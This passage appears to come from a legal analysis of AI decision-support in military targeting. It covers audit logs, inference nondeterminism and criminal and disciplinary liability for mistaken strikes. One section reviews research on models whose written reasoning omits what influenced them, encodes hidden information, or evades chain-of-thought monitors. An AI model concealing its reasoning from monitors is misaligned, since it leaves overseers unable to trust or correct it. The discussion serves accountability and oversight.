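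Overriding a sound recommendation is a harder case. Suppose the model advises waiting until ten at night, when the workers in a neighbouring factory go home, and the commander strikes at four in the afternoon. If a patrol had just reported that the launchers were being fuelled, the commander had newer information than the model and a good reason to act, even if the strike killed some of the workers. If the commander's only reason was a dislike of taking advice from software, waiting would have avoided those deaths with almost no loss of military advantage, and the decision probably breached the duty to take precautions. When a model has a strong test record, a commander may still depart from its advice but should be able to give a reason.

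Refusing a recommendation to attack carries much less legal risk than following one. If the commander does not strike and the launchers later kill friendly soldiers, superiors may ask hard questions, but the rules that protect enemy civilians do not oblige anyone to attack. This difference favours caution when the evidence is weak. Trabucco and Larsen see a drawback to caution, because commanders who come to expect certainty from AI may delay valid strikes while lawyers and analysts repeat one another's work.

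Some lawyers argue that the duty to take precautions can require a commander to use an AI tool. They reason that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and that using a tested tool is feasible if it is already available, works in two minutes and catches errors that people miss. Commanders already have to use the drones and satellite images that are practically available to them, and there seems to be little reason to exempt software.

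The argument has limits. The treaties do not oblige a poor state to buy the system that a rich one owns, and a tool is not really available to a headquarters whose officers have never trained on it. An unreliable tool could make verification worse by giving false reassurance. The duty would also cover only running the check, so the commander could still reject its result for a good reason.

The argument is persuasive within those limits, and it will probably become stronger as the tools improve. Before Maven was changed after the Minab strike, an officer could say that the platform did not flag inconsistent intelligence. Now that it does, an officer who has hours to check a fixed building and does not use this feature will find the omission harder to justify.

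## Recording the advice so that it can be examined later

Investigators can judge whether a commander skipped an easy check only if they can find out which checks the staff ran. They can interview human advisers and collect their notes, but they cannot interview a language model in the same way, and one line on a slide may be the only record of its advice. An audit log preserves the request, the material the system used, its answer, and what people did with that answer.

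### What an investigator has to find out

After the strike on Warehouse 6, an investigator would need to know what the officer asked, which documents the model drew on and how old they were, and what answer it produced. The investigator would also ask who changed the answer, who saw it and for how long, and why the commander followed it.

The log needs to include the standing instructions as well as the officer's question, because a length limit in the instructions might explain why the age of the database entry was left out. It also needs the text of the retrieved passages, not just references to them, because another agency may correct or delete an entry the following week. It should also list the passages that narrowly missed selection. The aid agency's message ranked thirteenth, so a log of only the twelve chosen passages would not show that the headquarters had it.

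A request also includes settings. An example in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* specifies the model's name, a maximum length, and several numbers that control how much the wording varies.

Technical details alone would not show who allowed the system to run. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose recording approvals and waivers alongside these details. They note that organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was running or who approved it, because the evidence is scattered across configuration files and emails. For targeting, *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that evaluators should examine the model together with its data, screens, operators, command structure and tempo. A log can capture some of the tempo by recording how many other decisions the commander made in the same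 hour.

A filled-in record for Warehouse 6, with invented details, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 04:12, intelligence officer asks which buildings near the port the missile brigade has used in two weeks, and which to strike first | Whether the officer asked for a ranking or the model added one |
| System instructions | Full text as sent, including "answer in under 100 words" | Whether a length limit could explain the missing date |
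| Model and approval | Version 4.1, which the chief of staff approved for summaries only | Whether anyone had approved this version for ranking targets |
| Settings | Temperature 0, seed 5, twelve passages | Whether the search limit kept the aid agency's message out |
| Sources | Text and date of the twelve passages; titles of the next ten | How old the evidence was, and whether the headquarters held a warning |
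| Output | 04:13, the full draft | Whether the model or an officer wrote "active military storage" |
| Edits | 04:19, officer corrects a place name; 04:31, section chief moves the conclusion to the top | Who changed the text, and whether they changed its meaning |
| Views | Officer and section chief opened no sources; commander had the slide open for 40 seconds and decided on 31 other targets that hour | Who saw the line, and how much time they had for it |
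| Decision and reason | 05:03, commander approves: "launchers present, may leave at dawn" | Why the commander did not wait for another check |

This record shows that the officer used the model to rank targets when it was approved only for summaries, a mistake the slide would have hidden. It also helps the commander, because it shows that the launchers may leave at dawn, which is a good reason not to wait. A log that stored only the word "approved" would have lost that reason.

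The viewing time is the weakest entry. The commander may have studied a slide that was open for 40 seconds or ignored it, and a spoken briefing or a printout leaves no record unless somebody notes it. The commander also has to enter the reason before learning the outcome, since people easily reconstruct their motives afterwards.

Ordinary software should write the log. Johansson and Riihonen doubt that a language model is suitable for logging, and a model could omit a date from a log as easily as from an estimate. Ojewale and colleagues also want a log that reveals tampering. One common method is to store each entry with a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone rewrites the 04:31 edit, the codes from that point on no longer match.

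### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An investigator who reruns the model to reproduce a mistake may well get a different answer, even with the recorded request and settings. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to many possible next fragments of text, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely fragment. The seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

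Setting a model's temperature to zero does not guarantee the same answer each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model, given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (fragments of text), after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

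The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the model's calculations add numbers together. The answer an officer receives can therefore depend on how busy the server was at the time. Storing the seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the random choices, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

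These tiny differences matter when two fragments are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show that "have" was ahead of "know" by 46.65 to 46.64 percent in one run, while "know" was ahead in another. They tested models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a hard mathematics test had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across these combinations. When the computer did the same calculations with more digits, the variation on that test disappeared.

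Even an automatically inserted date can change a model's answer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's template added the current date to its instructions. When tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of prompts produced differences that could have been mistaken for a hardware effect. The log therefore has to store the instructions exactly as the software sent them, not just the template.

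Engineers can remove most of these differences if they control the servers. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slowed one test from 26 seconds to 42. A later version described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) was about 34 percent slower than normal on average. Cooper and colleagues got identical results from the main calculations on three generations of chips.

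None of this helps if the model is no longer available. On 30 September, Anthropic announced in its *Release notes* (2026) that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its public service two months later. Some of its newer models also reject requests that set a temperature. Military contracts may have different terms, but an armed force that wants to examine a model years later must either require the supplier to keep that version or hold a copy itself.

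The stored output proves what the staff received, so an inquiry does not need an identical rerun for that. Reruns are more useful for estimating how often the model makes a particular mistake. If 900 of 1,000 reruns leave out the age of the database entry, testers should have caught the problem. If only three do, a test of 100 runs would have missed it about three times in four (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), and the testers are much harder to blame.

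### Why a model's own reasons are weak evidence

If an investigator asked the model why it put Warehouse 6 first, it would probably give a fluent explanation. That explanation would be new text written to answer the new question, not a record of the calculation behind the ranking.

Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence because it comes before the answer, but it can still mislead. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this happens. The model may already have settled on an answer and then produce a justification for it. Writing the text may let the model do calculations that the words do not describe. Or the wording may carry information in a code that a human reader cannot see.

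*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how often models mention something that influenced them. Young gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or supposedly leaked information. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In its reasoning and its answer | 32.4% |
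| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The share of cases with a mention only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 percent across models. Young cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025), which found that reasoning models acknowledged some types of hint as rarely as 25 percent of the time.

The exact percentages depend on the method. Young searched for keywords, including ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", so the count may include irrelevant mentions and miss paraphrases. *Lie to Me* (2026) graded models' reasoning in two ways and found 69.7 percent of it faithful by one and 82.6 percent by the other. Still, a gap as large as Young's is a good reason to store the reasoning as well as the answer. In the invented case, the reasoning might mention the nine-year-old database entry even though the draft does not.

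A correct answer does not prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school-level mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially when the problems were harder.

The newest models may make this harder. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI notes that its concerns about evasion come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also cites work by Guan and colleagues, who found that most leading models can be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly. An investigator can therefore use a model's written reasoning to find leads,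 but should not treat it as a reliable account of how the model reached its recommendation.

If the request was saved, the investigator can test the old database entry's effect more directly by running the request 200 times with the entry and 200 times without it. If Warehouse 6 comes first in 190 runs with the entry and only 40 without it, the entry strongly affects the model's ranking, whatever reasons appeared in its output. Adding the aid agency's message to the request would similarly show whether a wider search would have produced a warning. These tests measure what the model tends to do, so they cannot prove what caused the answer the officer received.

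### What the rules require

Several military policies on AI include a duty of traceability. The Pentagon's 2020 principles call for "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation, and the 2023 Political Declaration uses similar language. These duties mostly concern how developers build and document a system. A force could fully meet them and still have no record of the advice a commander received from a model on a particular occasion.

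The Cove proposes a record closer to the one for Warehouse 6. After each strike that began with an AI recommendation, the unit would note the model, its confidence score, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. The article leaves each unit to decide how long to keep the record. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the US House committee's defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences planning and target development. Hudson objects that the bill would neither suspend a system after grave civilian harm nor guarantee a public explanation.

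The European Union's AI Act has a firmer logging rule. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and users must generally keep the logs for at least six months. But Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A supplier that sells the same product to police forces may have to build the logging anyway, and an army could then get it at little extra cost.

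Keeping logs for six months would be too short for investigating a wrongful strike. Under that limit, logs from the day of the Minab strike could have been deleted in late August, and the Pentagon has still not published its inquiry. The International Criminal Court has no time limit for war crimes, so a log might matter decades later. Suppliers may keep logs for much less time. Anthropic's release notes specify 30 days of data retention for some of its newest models on the public service, so a military customer needs to keep its own copy. The US Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions, but it does not specify which parts of a model's answer they must keep.

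Classification limits who can read the surviving records. The log for Warehouse 6 includes an intercepted phone call, and if the headquarters stores everything in one file, the whole file takes the call's classification. Storing the sources separately would let an investigator with a lower clearance at least see the times, the edits and who approved the strike. US classification rules forbid officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law or an administrative error, but an outsider who cannot see the file will struggle to show that an official did so.

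### Do logs sharpen accountability?

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. Filler argues that logs can still make accountability clearer, because human decisions under stress are opaque too and an AI system can record what went into its output. The Warehouse 6 record supports this, because without it the officer, the section chief and the commander could each say they had assumed someone else had read the sources.

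Filler also warns that leaders may use layers of computation and procedure as "moral insulation", and a log can become one of those layers. If officers must type a reason for each of 1,000 targets, at 15 seconds each, the work takes more than four hours, and they will soon paste in the same sentence every time. A log full of "reviewed and lawful" then protects the officers while recording almost nothing about their judgement. A headquarters could reduce this problem by letting software fill in most fields and asking for a written reason only when the evidence is old, a warning is present, or the commander rejects the advice. Investigators could also compare entries. An officer who forwarded 400 drafts without opening a single source would have trouble claiming that the Warehouse 6 draft was an exception.

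Selective release is harder to prevent, because the organisation under investigation usually holds the log. It could publish the 40 seconds in which the commander viewed the slide and withhold the list that includes the aid agency's message. The linked codes offer some protection. If an inspector outside the chain of command receives the latest code every day, the inspector can detect whether the headquarters later deletes or alters an entry, without seeing any secrets. But this method cannot force the headquarters to release an entry or detect something that was never logged.

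Some records may be out of the military's reach. Maven runs on Amazon's servers, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, so the evidence about one answer may be spread across Amazon, Palantir and the company that supplies the model. On Anthropic's public service, some newer models leave out the text of their reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary. A headquarters could then store everything it received and still lack the full reasoning. The Cove describes a similar problem between allies, when a commander relies on a partner's tool and cannot fully audit it.

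Suppliers have reason to withhold raw reasoning, because competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. AI developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, under agreed terms. Armed forces could require the same access in their contracts. They would have to do so before the system enters service, because a supplier that fears liability for a strike has little reason to volunteer its records afterwards.

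## Choosing a charge: direct, command and disciplinary liability

A complete log could show who approved the strike on Warehouse 6 and which sources that person had opened. A prosecutor would still have to choose a charge, which determines which log entries matter. Convicting a commander of attacking civilians requires proof of what the commander knew, while for neglect of duty it may be enough to prove that the commander skipped a required check. Past cases offer little guidance because, as Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

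### Direct responsibility

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes in Article 8. In the text that the International Criminal Court (2021) publishes, four of them could apply to a strike based on bad advice in a war between states:

- intentionally directing attacks against civilians who are not taking part in the fighting;
- intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects;
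- intentionally directing attacks against hospitals, buildings dedicated to education and similar places, unless they are military objectives;
- intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage.

Article 30 requires intent and knowledge by default for all the court's crimes. Under the article, a person also intends a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The commander in the Warehouse 6 example meant to fire the missile but believed that the building was a military store, and so did not knowingly attack a civilian object.

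Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it "negates the mental element". The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. The reasonable commander standard is stricter. A commander who trusted a model's summary for poor reasons may therefore have breached the duty to verify targets, which makes the attack unlawful, without having the knowledge that the crime requires. An absurd belief still counts against the commander as evidence, because judges may not accept that anyone held it.

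Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can be enough for guilt. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, but not negligently. ICC judges have been stricter. In 2008 they required direct intent for the crime of attacking civilians, and in 2014 the court's appeals judges read "will occur" in Article 30 as virtual certainty. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that Article 30 allows a lower standard, under which a person who accepts a serious risk and goes ahead is guilty. The wording weighs against this reading, since the article says "will occur" rather than "may occur". National courts applying customary law would have more freedom to accept recklessness.

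This dispute affects how lawyers see Minab. Just Security saw no intentional attack there, but Marta Bo took the opposite view in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but correctly argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She then concludes that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one, which goes further than the evidence. Painted walls and a playground on a satellite image prove knowledge only in someone who looked at the image, and reportedly nobody did.

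The ICC is unlikely to try a case over Minab. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined it, so it could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction over these events or if the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred them. American prosecutors would use American law. The federal war crimes statute excludes deaths from collateral damage or a lawful attack, as Just Security points out. The military's code is broader. Its offence of involuntary manslaughter requires only culpable negligence, which is a disregard for foreseeable harm that is worse than ordinary carelessness. A court-martial could therefore convict an officer who never knew that the building was a school.

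### Command responsibility from Yamashita to Bemba

The founding case of command responsibility was the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. Japanese troops there killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. Yamashita said that American attacks had cut his communications and that he had known nothing about the killings. An American military commission convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control his troops, without making clear whether it thought he had known. The US Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority to try him in February 1946, over two dissents, and the army hanged him that month.

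The US military applied a more lenient rule to one of its own officers. In 1971 a court-martial tried Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had carried out the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. The judge told the panel that it could convict him as a commander only if he had actually known that his men were killing civilians, and the panel acquitted him.

Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute is now the most detailed version of the doctrine. For a military commander, a prosecutor has to prove that:

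1. the accused had effective command or authority, and control, over certain forces;
2. those forces committed a crime that the court can try;
3. the crime resulted from the accused's failure to control them properly;
4. the accused knew, or "should have known" in the circumstances, that the forces were committing such crimes or about to;
5. the accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation.

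Article 28(b) sets a stricter test for other superiors, such as civilian officials, who must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Levine's *The Doctrine of Command Responsibility and Its Application to Superior Civilian Leadership* calls this split between military and civilian superiors unique in the doctrine's history.

Just Security's analysis of Minab mistakenly applies the civilian test to commanders. Under the military test, which is the correct one, a commander who was never warned can still be guilty for failing to find out. A defence secretary would normally fall under the civilian test, unless the judges found the secretary was effectively acting as a military commander.

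The ICC also tried Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, under Article 28(a). He had sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002, where its fighters murdered, raped and pillaged. The court convicted him in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops in a foreign country, and that a court must not use hindsight to list everything a commander might have done. The ruling would help a commander who ordered an inquiry after hearing that officers were approving targets without reading the files, even if the inquiry achieved little.

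### Why software is not a subordinate

The second element on the Article 28 list is a crime by the commander's forces. Case Matrix Network's guidelines on command responsibility treat it as a separate element, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* describes the underlying duty as controlling members of the armed forces and "other persons". A language model is not a person and cannot commit a war crime. Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, which Bo cites, makes the same point about autonomous weapons in its title.

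The human staff usually have not committed the underlying crime either. In the telephone exchange example, none of the staff knew that families were upstairs, so none of them intentionally attacked civilians, and the commander had no subordinate's crime to prevent. Minab looks similar on the reported facts. Just Security is probably right that Article 28 is unlikely to apply, but mainly for lack of a subordinate's crime.

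Command responsibility fits when subordinates use the software to commit crimes. Suppose a section chief reads the aid agency's message about Warehouse 6, deletes the warning and keeps the building on the list to meet a daily quota. If the strike goes ahead, the section chief may be guilty of a war crime. A commander who had received complaints about deleted warnings and failed to investigate them could then be liable under Article 28, even if the commander had never heard of Warehouse 6.

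### Dereliction and administrative action

A disciplinary charge depends less on what anyone knew about the target. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US military's criminal code, makes dereliction of duty an offence. The prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully, through neglect or through "culpable inefficiency". An officer who tried hard but failed only for lack of ability is not guilty.

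The first element, duty, causes the most trouble in cases involving AI advice. A duty can come from a regulation, an order, a standing procedure or custom, but it must belong to the accused. A written rule that the head of intelligence must block records above a certain age is a much better basis for a charge than "the staff verifies targets", which is a poor basis for charging one major. Some officers may prefer not to put such a rule in writing for that reason.

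The maximum penalty for negligent dereliction is three months' confinement, or 18 months and a bad-conduct discharge if it results in death. Few cases reach a court-martial. A superior can instead impose non-judicial punishment, such as a loss of pay, or use administrative measures, such as a reprimand or removal from command. An administrative inquiry need only find that misconduct was more likely than not, while a court-martial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2002 an American pilot mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan and killed four. The Air Force first charged him with involuntary manslaughter, but two years later he received a reprimand and lost about $5,700 in pay for dereliction.

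The code does not normally apply to civilians, so a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency could lose a job or a promotion but would not face a court-martial. Under the code, non-judicial punishment must come within two years of the offence and most charges within five. For a failure on the day of the Minab strike, those deadlines are February 2028 and February 2031.

### The Kunduz hospital

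On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had given its coordinates to US forces days earlier. The crew was looking for a government building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had taken off early, without a full briefing and without the no-strike list loaded. When the aircraft's sensors pointed to an empty field, the crew picked a large building nearby that roughly matched the description.

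About a minute before firing, the crew sent the building's coordinates to its headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but did not notice that the coordinates matched. MSF phoned and texted American and Afghan officials during the attack, and the firing continued.

The US military's investigation, released the following April, found that people had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that none of them had known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received punishments such as suspension, removal from command or a reprimand, but nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who then led Central Command, said the military reserves the term "war crime" for intentional acts. MSF asked for an independent investigation but did not get one.

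These are about the most severe consequences that have followed a mistaken American strike with many civilian victims. After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller uses this sort of record to argue that AI creates an accountability problem only if it lets more people escape punishment than human error already does. Bo replies that the existing gap does not justify another, and that armed forces can use the word "mistake" to cover failures of a whole system. Kunduz supports her second point, because the headquarters had the correct information and ordinary software could have compared the two sets of coordinates in a second.

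### The charges applied to Minab

| Route | Main obstacle on the reported facts | Missing fact that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| War crime by direct responsibility | Nobody who chose or approved the target is known to have realised it was a school | Whether any of them saw the analyst's correction, a recent image or another sign of children |
| Involuntary manslaughter | Several offices share the failure | Whether one officer ignored an obvious risk, and would have stopped the strike by acting on it |
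| Command responsibility | No known crime by a subordinate | Whether a subordinate knowingly left the school on the list, and what the commander had heard |
| Dereliction of duty | No publicly known person held the duty to check this record | Who had to compare it with recent imagery, and why that person did not |
| Administrative action | None in law | Whether the unreleased findings fault anyone by name |

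Dereliction is the most plausible criminal charge, because nobody carried out the required check. A targeting officer would argue in defence that there were several hundred records to review and no time to open the images. If that is true, the neglect may lie with whoever set the schedule or cut the staff. Investigators' interviews with service members could settle the point. An officer who saw children on a live feed after the first impact and could still have stopped the next missile would be in a far worse position than anyone who had only relied on the old record.

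Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the United States to "discipline or prosecute those responsible". If the Pentagon follows its practice after Kunduz, it will discipline rather than prosecute them. The UN mission's view that the failure "went beyond mere negligence" would support a more serious charge, but a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person's conduct fit that description.

### When a warning or an error rate gives notice

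A warning can make an otherwise honest mistake reckless or even knowing, depending on how specific the warning was and who received it. A commander who reads that Warehouse 6 has "possible families inside" is aware of the risk to that building. If only a duty officer opened the warning, it supports just those charges against the commander that do not require awareness, such as neglecting a duty to read warnings.

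Warnings about a whole database are weaker evidence than warnings about a particular target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays CNN's reporting, says that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. If a senior commander knew this and launched the attacks anyway, that is some evidence of recklessness towards the people living near every target whose record had not been updated, but it does not show that the commander knew one of those targets was a school. A court or disciplinary board would want to know whether anyone suggested postponing strikes on the targets with the oldest records.

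Known error rates raise a harder question, and the leading example is Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza. According to press reports that Scharf and Bazzy collect, Lavender scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 based on how closely they resembled known militants, using signs such as changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with a militant. People who scored above a threshold, which officers adjusted, became potential targets. The system reportedly marked up to 37,000 men. Its use spread once it was about 90 percent accurate, which meant that about one in ten people it marked was marked wrongly.

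Suppose a commander knows that figure and approves 50 names without further checks. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the 50 is not a militant is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

A prosecutor could argue that the commander was virtually certain to hit a civilian, and so knew this would happen "in the ordinary course of events". The defence would answer that the commander thought each person named was probably a fighter, and that expecting some attacks to go wrong is different from directing an attack at civilians. Every air force that attacks a thousand targets knows that a few will be mistakes, and no court has treated that knowledge alone as intent. The defence would probably win at the ICC. The prosecutor would have a much easier case in a court that accepted recklessness, particularly if the reports of 20-second reviews are right, because a longer review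 was an easy way to reduce a known risk.

A commander also can't tell from an overall error rate which names are wrong, but a pattern in the errors helps identify them. If testers find that most of a system's errors involve people who inherited a militant's old phone, or buildings whose records are more than five years old, the commander knows which targets to check, and failing to check them is much harder to excuse. Since Minab, every US commander has had notice that an old entry for a site beside a base may describe a building that has changed hands.

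For command responsibility, the notice has to concern crimes by people. A report that Lavender misidentifies one man in ten does not meet this requirement because it concerns software. A commander who receives a report that reviewers are approving men they know to be civilians as targets has notice of crimes by subordinates, and therefore a duty to stop and punish those subordinates.

### Software as a subordinate or an accomplice

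Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close these gaps by reinterpreting existing law. They first propose that courts treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders already have to train their subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and punish them afterwards. For software, training would mean testing and updating it, and intervening would mean monitoring it with the power to override. Since nobody can punish software, discipline would fall on the people behind it. Developers, procurement officers and operators could count as commanders of the parts they control, under the lenient "should have known" test.

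Their second proposal treats the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who rely on it as accessories. It is based on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 for supplying weapons for a massacre in the village of Bogoro. Katanga had knowingly helped the group that carried out the killings, though he did not carry them out himself. Scharf and Bazzy argue that someone who knowingly supplies or uses a dangerous targeting system makes a similar contribution.

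Scharf and Bazzy make two good practical arguments. States are unlikely to agree on a new treaty, and a rule that punishes people only for what they knew rewards those who avoid learning how their systems fail. They also reject strict liability, which would convict people without any fault. Other scholars had tried to base strict liability on the Yugoslavia tribunal's widest form of group liability, but Scharf and Bazzy point out that even this form required the crimes to be foreseeable. The ICC has never applied that form, and the tribunal for Cambodia rejected it.

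The statute's text is a serious obstacle to both proposals. Article 22 requires judges to construe crimes strictly, forbids them to extend a definition "by analogy", and resolves ambiguity in favour of the accused. Calling software a subordinate extends the definition by analogy. Even if a court accepted it, Article 28 would still require a crime by that subordinate, and Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that the software has no agency or intent.

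Accessory liability under Article 25(3)(d) requires a "group of persons acting with a common purpose". The accused must also contribute intentionally, either with the aim of furthering the group's criminal purpose or knowing that the group intends the crime. Katanga knew that the fighters meant to attack the villagers. A planner who uses Lavender alongside officers trying to kill militants does not know of any such plan unless the officers actually have one. In that case, the officers are the required group, and the software does not need to be a perpetrator.

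They also attribute roughly 25,000 deaths in Gaza to strikes on targets that AI systems had identified, but the footnote gives the number of targets struck in the first weeks, not the number of deaths. Their description of the duties is more useful than their theory of liability, because an army could already issue standing orders requiring testing, monitoring and override, and a breach would then be dereliction under existing law.

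### Presuming that the commander was reckless

In *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, Cho (2026) proposes that courts presume recklessness, instead of requiring the prosecutor to prove it, when a commander authorised a high-risk decision-support system or failed to prevent its use. The commander could rebut the presumption by showing due diligence. The argument for this is that victims and foreign prosecutors cannot see the test results, the log or the briefing, whereas the commander's side can. A commander who had asked for error rates and ordered checks could quickly prove that they had.

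The Rome Statute as it stands rules out a presumption of recklessness. Article 66 puts the burden of proof on the prosecutor, and Article 67 protects the accused from "any reversal of the burden of proof". In most cases the presumption would also be insufficient for a conviction, because the ICC generally requires intent and knowledge, and presuming that a commander was reckless establishes neither.

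A formal presumption against commanders whose records are missing also raises a fairness problem. The armed forces or the supplier may hold the log, and a commander who has left the service may have no right to a classified file that would prove diligence. Two commanders who behaved identically could get different verdicts because only one headquarters kept its records. The presumption is more defensible outside a criminal trial. A promotion board or an administrative inquiry could require an officer to explain which checks took place, as long as the officer has access to the records. Judges in a criminal case can draw their own conclusions from a missing test report without a formal presumption.

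### Moving liability to acquisition officials

Jenks and Roff worry, by contrast, that the law may ask too much of commanders. They argue that commanders cannot meet the "should have known" standard when AI-enabled systems carry out many tasks at once. They propose "acquisition accountability" instead, under which the officials who reviewed and validated the system would answer for due diligence. If a violation was objectively foreseeable, those officials "and not the commander" should face criminal liability.

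Some evidence supports shifting attention away from the last person in the chain. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which control had moved to automated systems but the pilot still got the blame. She fears that courts will treat the operators of targeting systems the same way. If an official approved a model even though it regularly dropped dates from summaries in tests, that official had a better chance to prevent the Warehouse 6 strike than an officer working at four in the morning.

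But Jenks and Roff wrote about autonomous systems, whereas a commander who receives advice can still ask for the sources. Both the commander and somebody else can be at fault, and excusing the commander because the other person was careless would remove a useful check. Foreseeability is also a test of negligence, and no war crime in Article 8 covers negligent procurement. The accessory rule for people who provide the means for a crime applies only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an official who buys software for lawful use does not have that purpose.

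The further an official's approval of a system is from a strike, the harder it is to prove the official liable. Years may pass between the two, during which the supplier replaces the model, another agency lets its records go out of date and a headquarters starts using a summarising tool to rank targets. An official can fairly be blamed for the version and uses that the tests covered, but hardly at all for others. Officials who feared prison for a missed fault might also reject tools that would have saved civilians, or demand so many signatures that nobody could say who had decided. No new law is needed for the clearest case, because a uniformed officer who approves a system without running the tests that regulations require can already be charged with dereliction.

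## Deciding whether the supplier shares liability

The company selling a model may already know about its faults when an official approves it without running the required tests. Several companies and agencies usually contribute to one recommendation, so a court first has to work out which of them caused the error. As far as is publicly known, no court has held a supplier liable for deaths that followed from a language model's advice to a military staff.

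### Four parties and their failures

The developer trains the model, the platform builder connects it to files and screens, the data owner maintains the records, and the state decides what to buy and how to use it. For Warehouse 6, the failures might divide like this:

| Party | Failure it could answer for | Failure it could fairly blame on another party |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its tests showed that the model drops dates from summaries, and it told nobody | The database entry was nine years old |
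| Platform builder | The search passed on twelve passages and gave no sign that it had left others out | The model worded the draft misleadingly |
| Data owner | Nobody reviewed the entry for nine years | An officer used the entry without checking its date |
| State | It never asked for a date check, and it cut the analysts who might have noticed | The developer hid its test results |

According to a statement attributed to Palantir, which built Maven, the company "is not responsible for the underlying data". That is reasonable for the content of a record, such as the false label on the Minab school. But the platform's designers decide whether users see a record's age beside its label, and whether the software compares the label with recent images.

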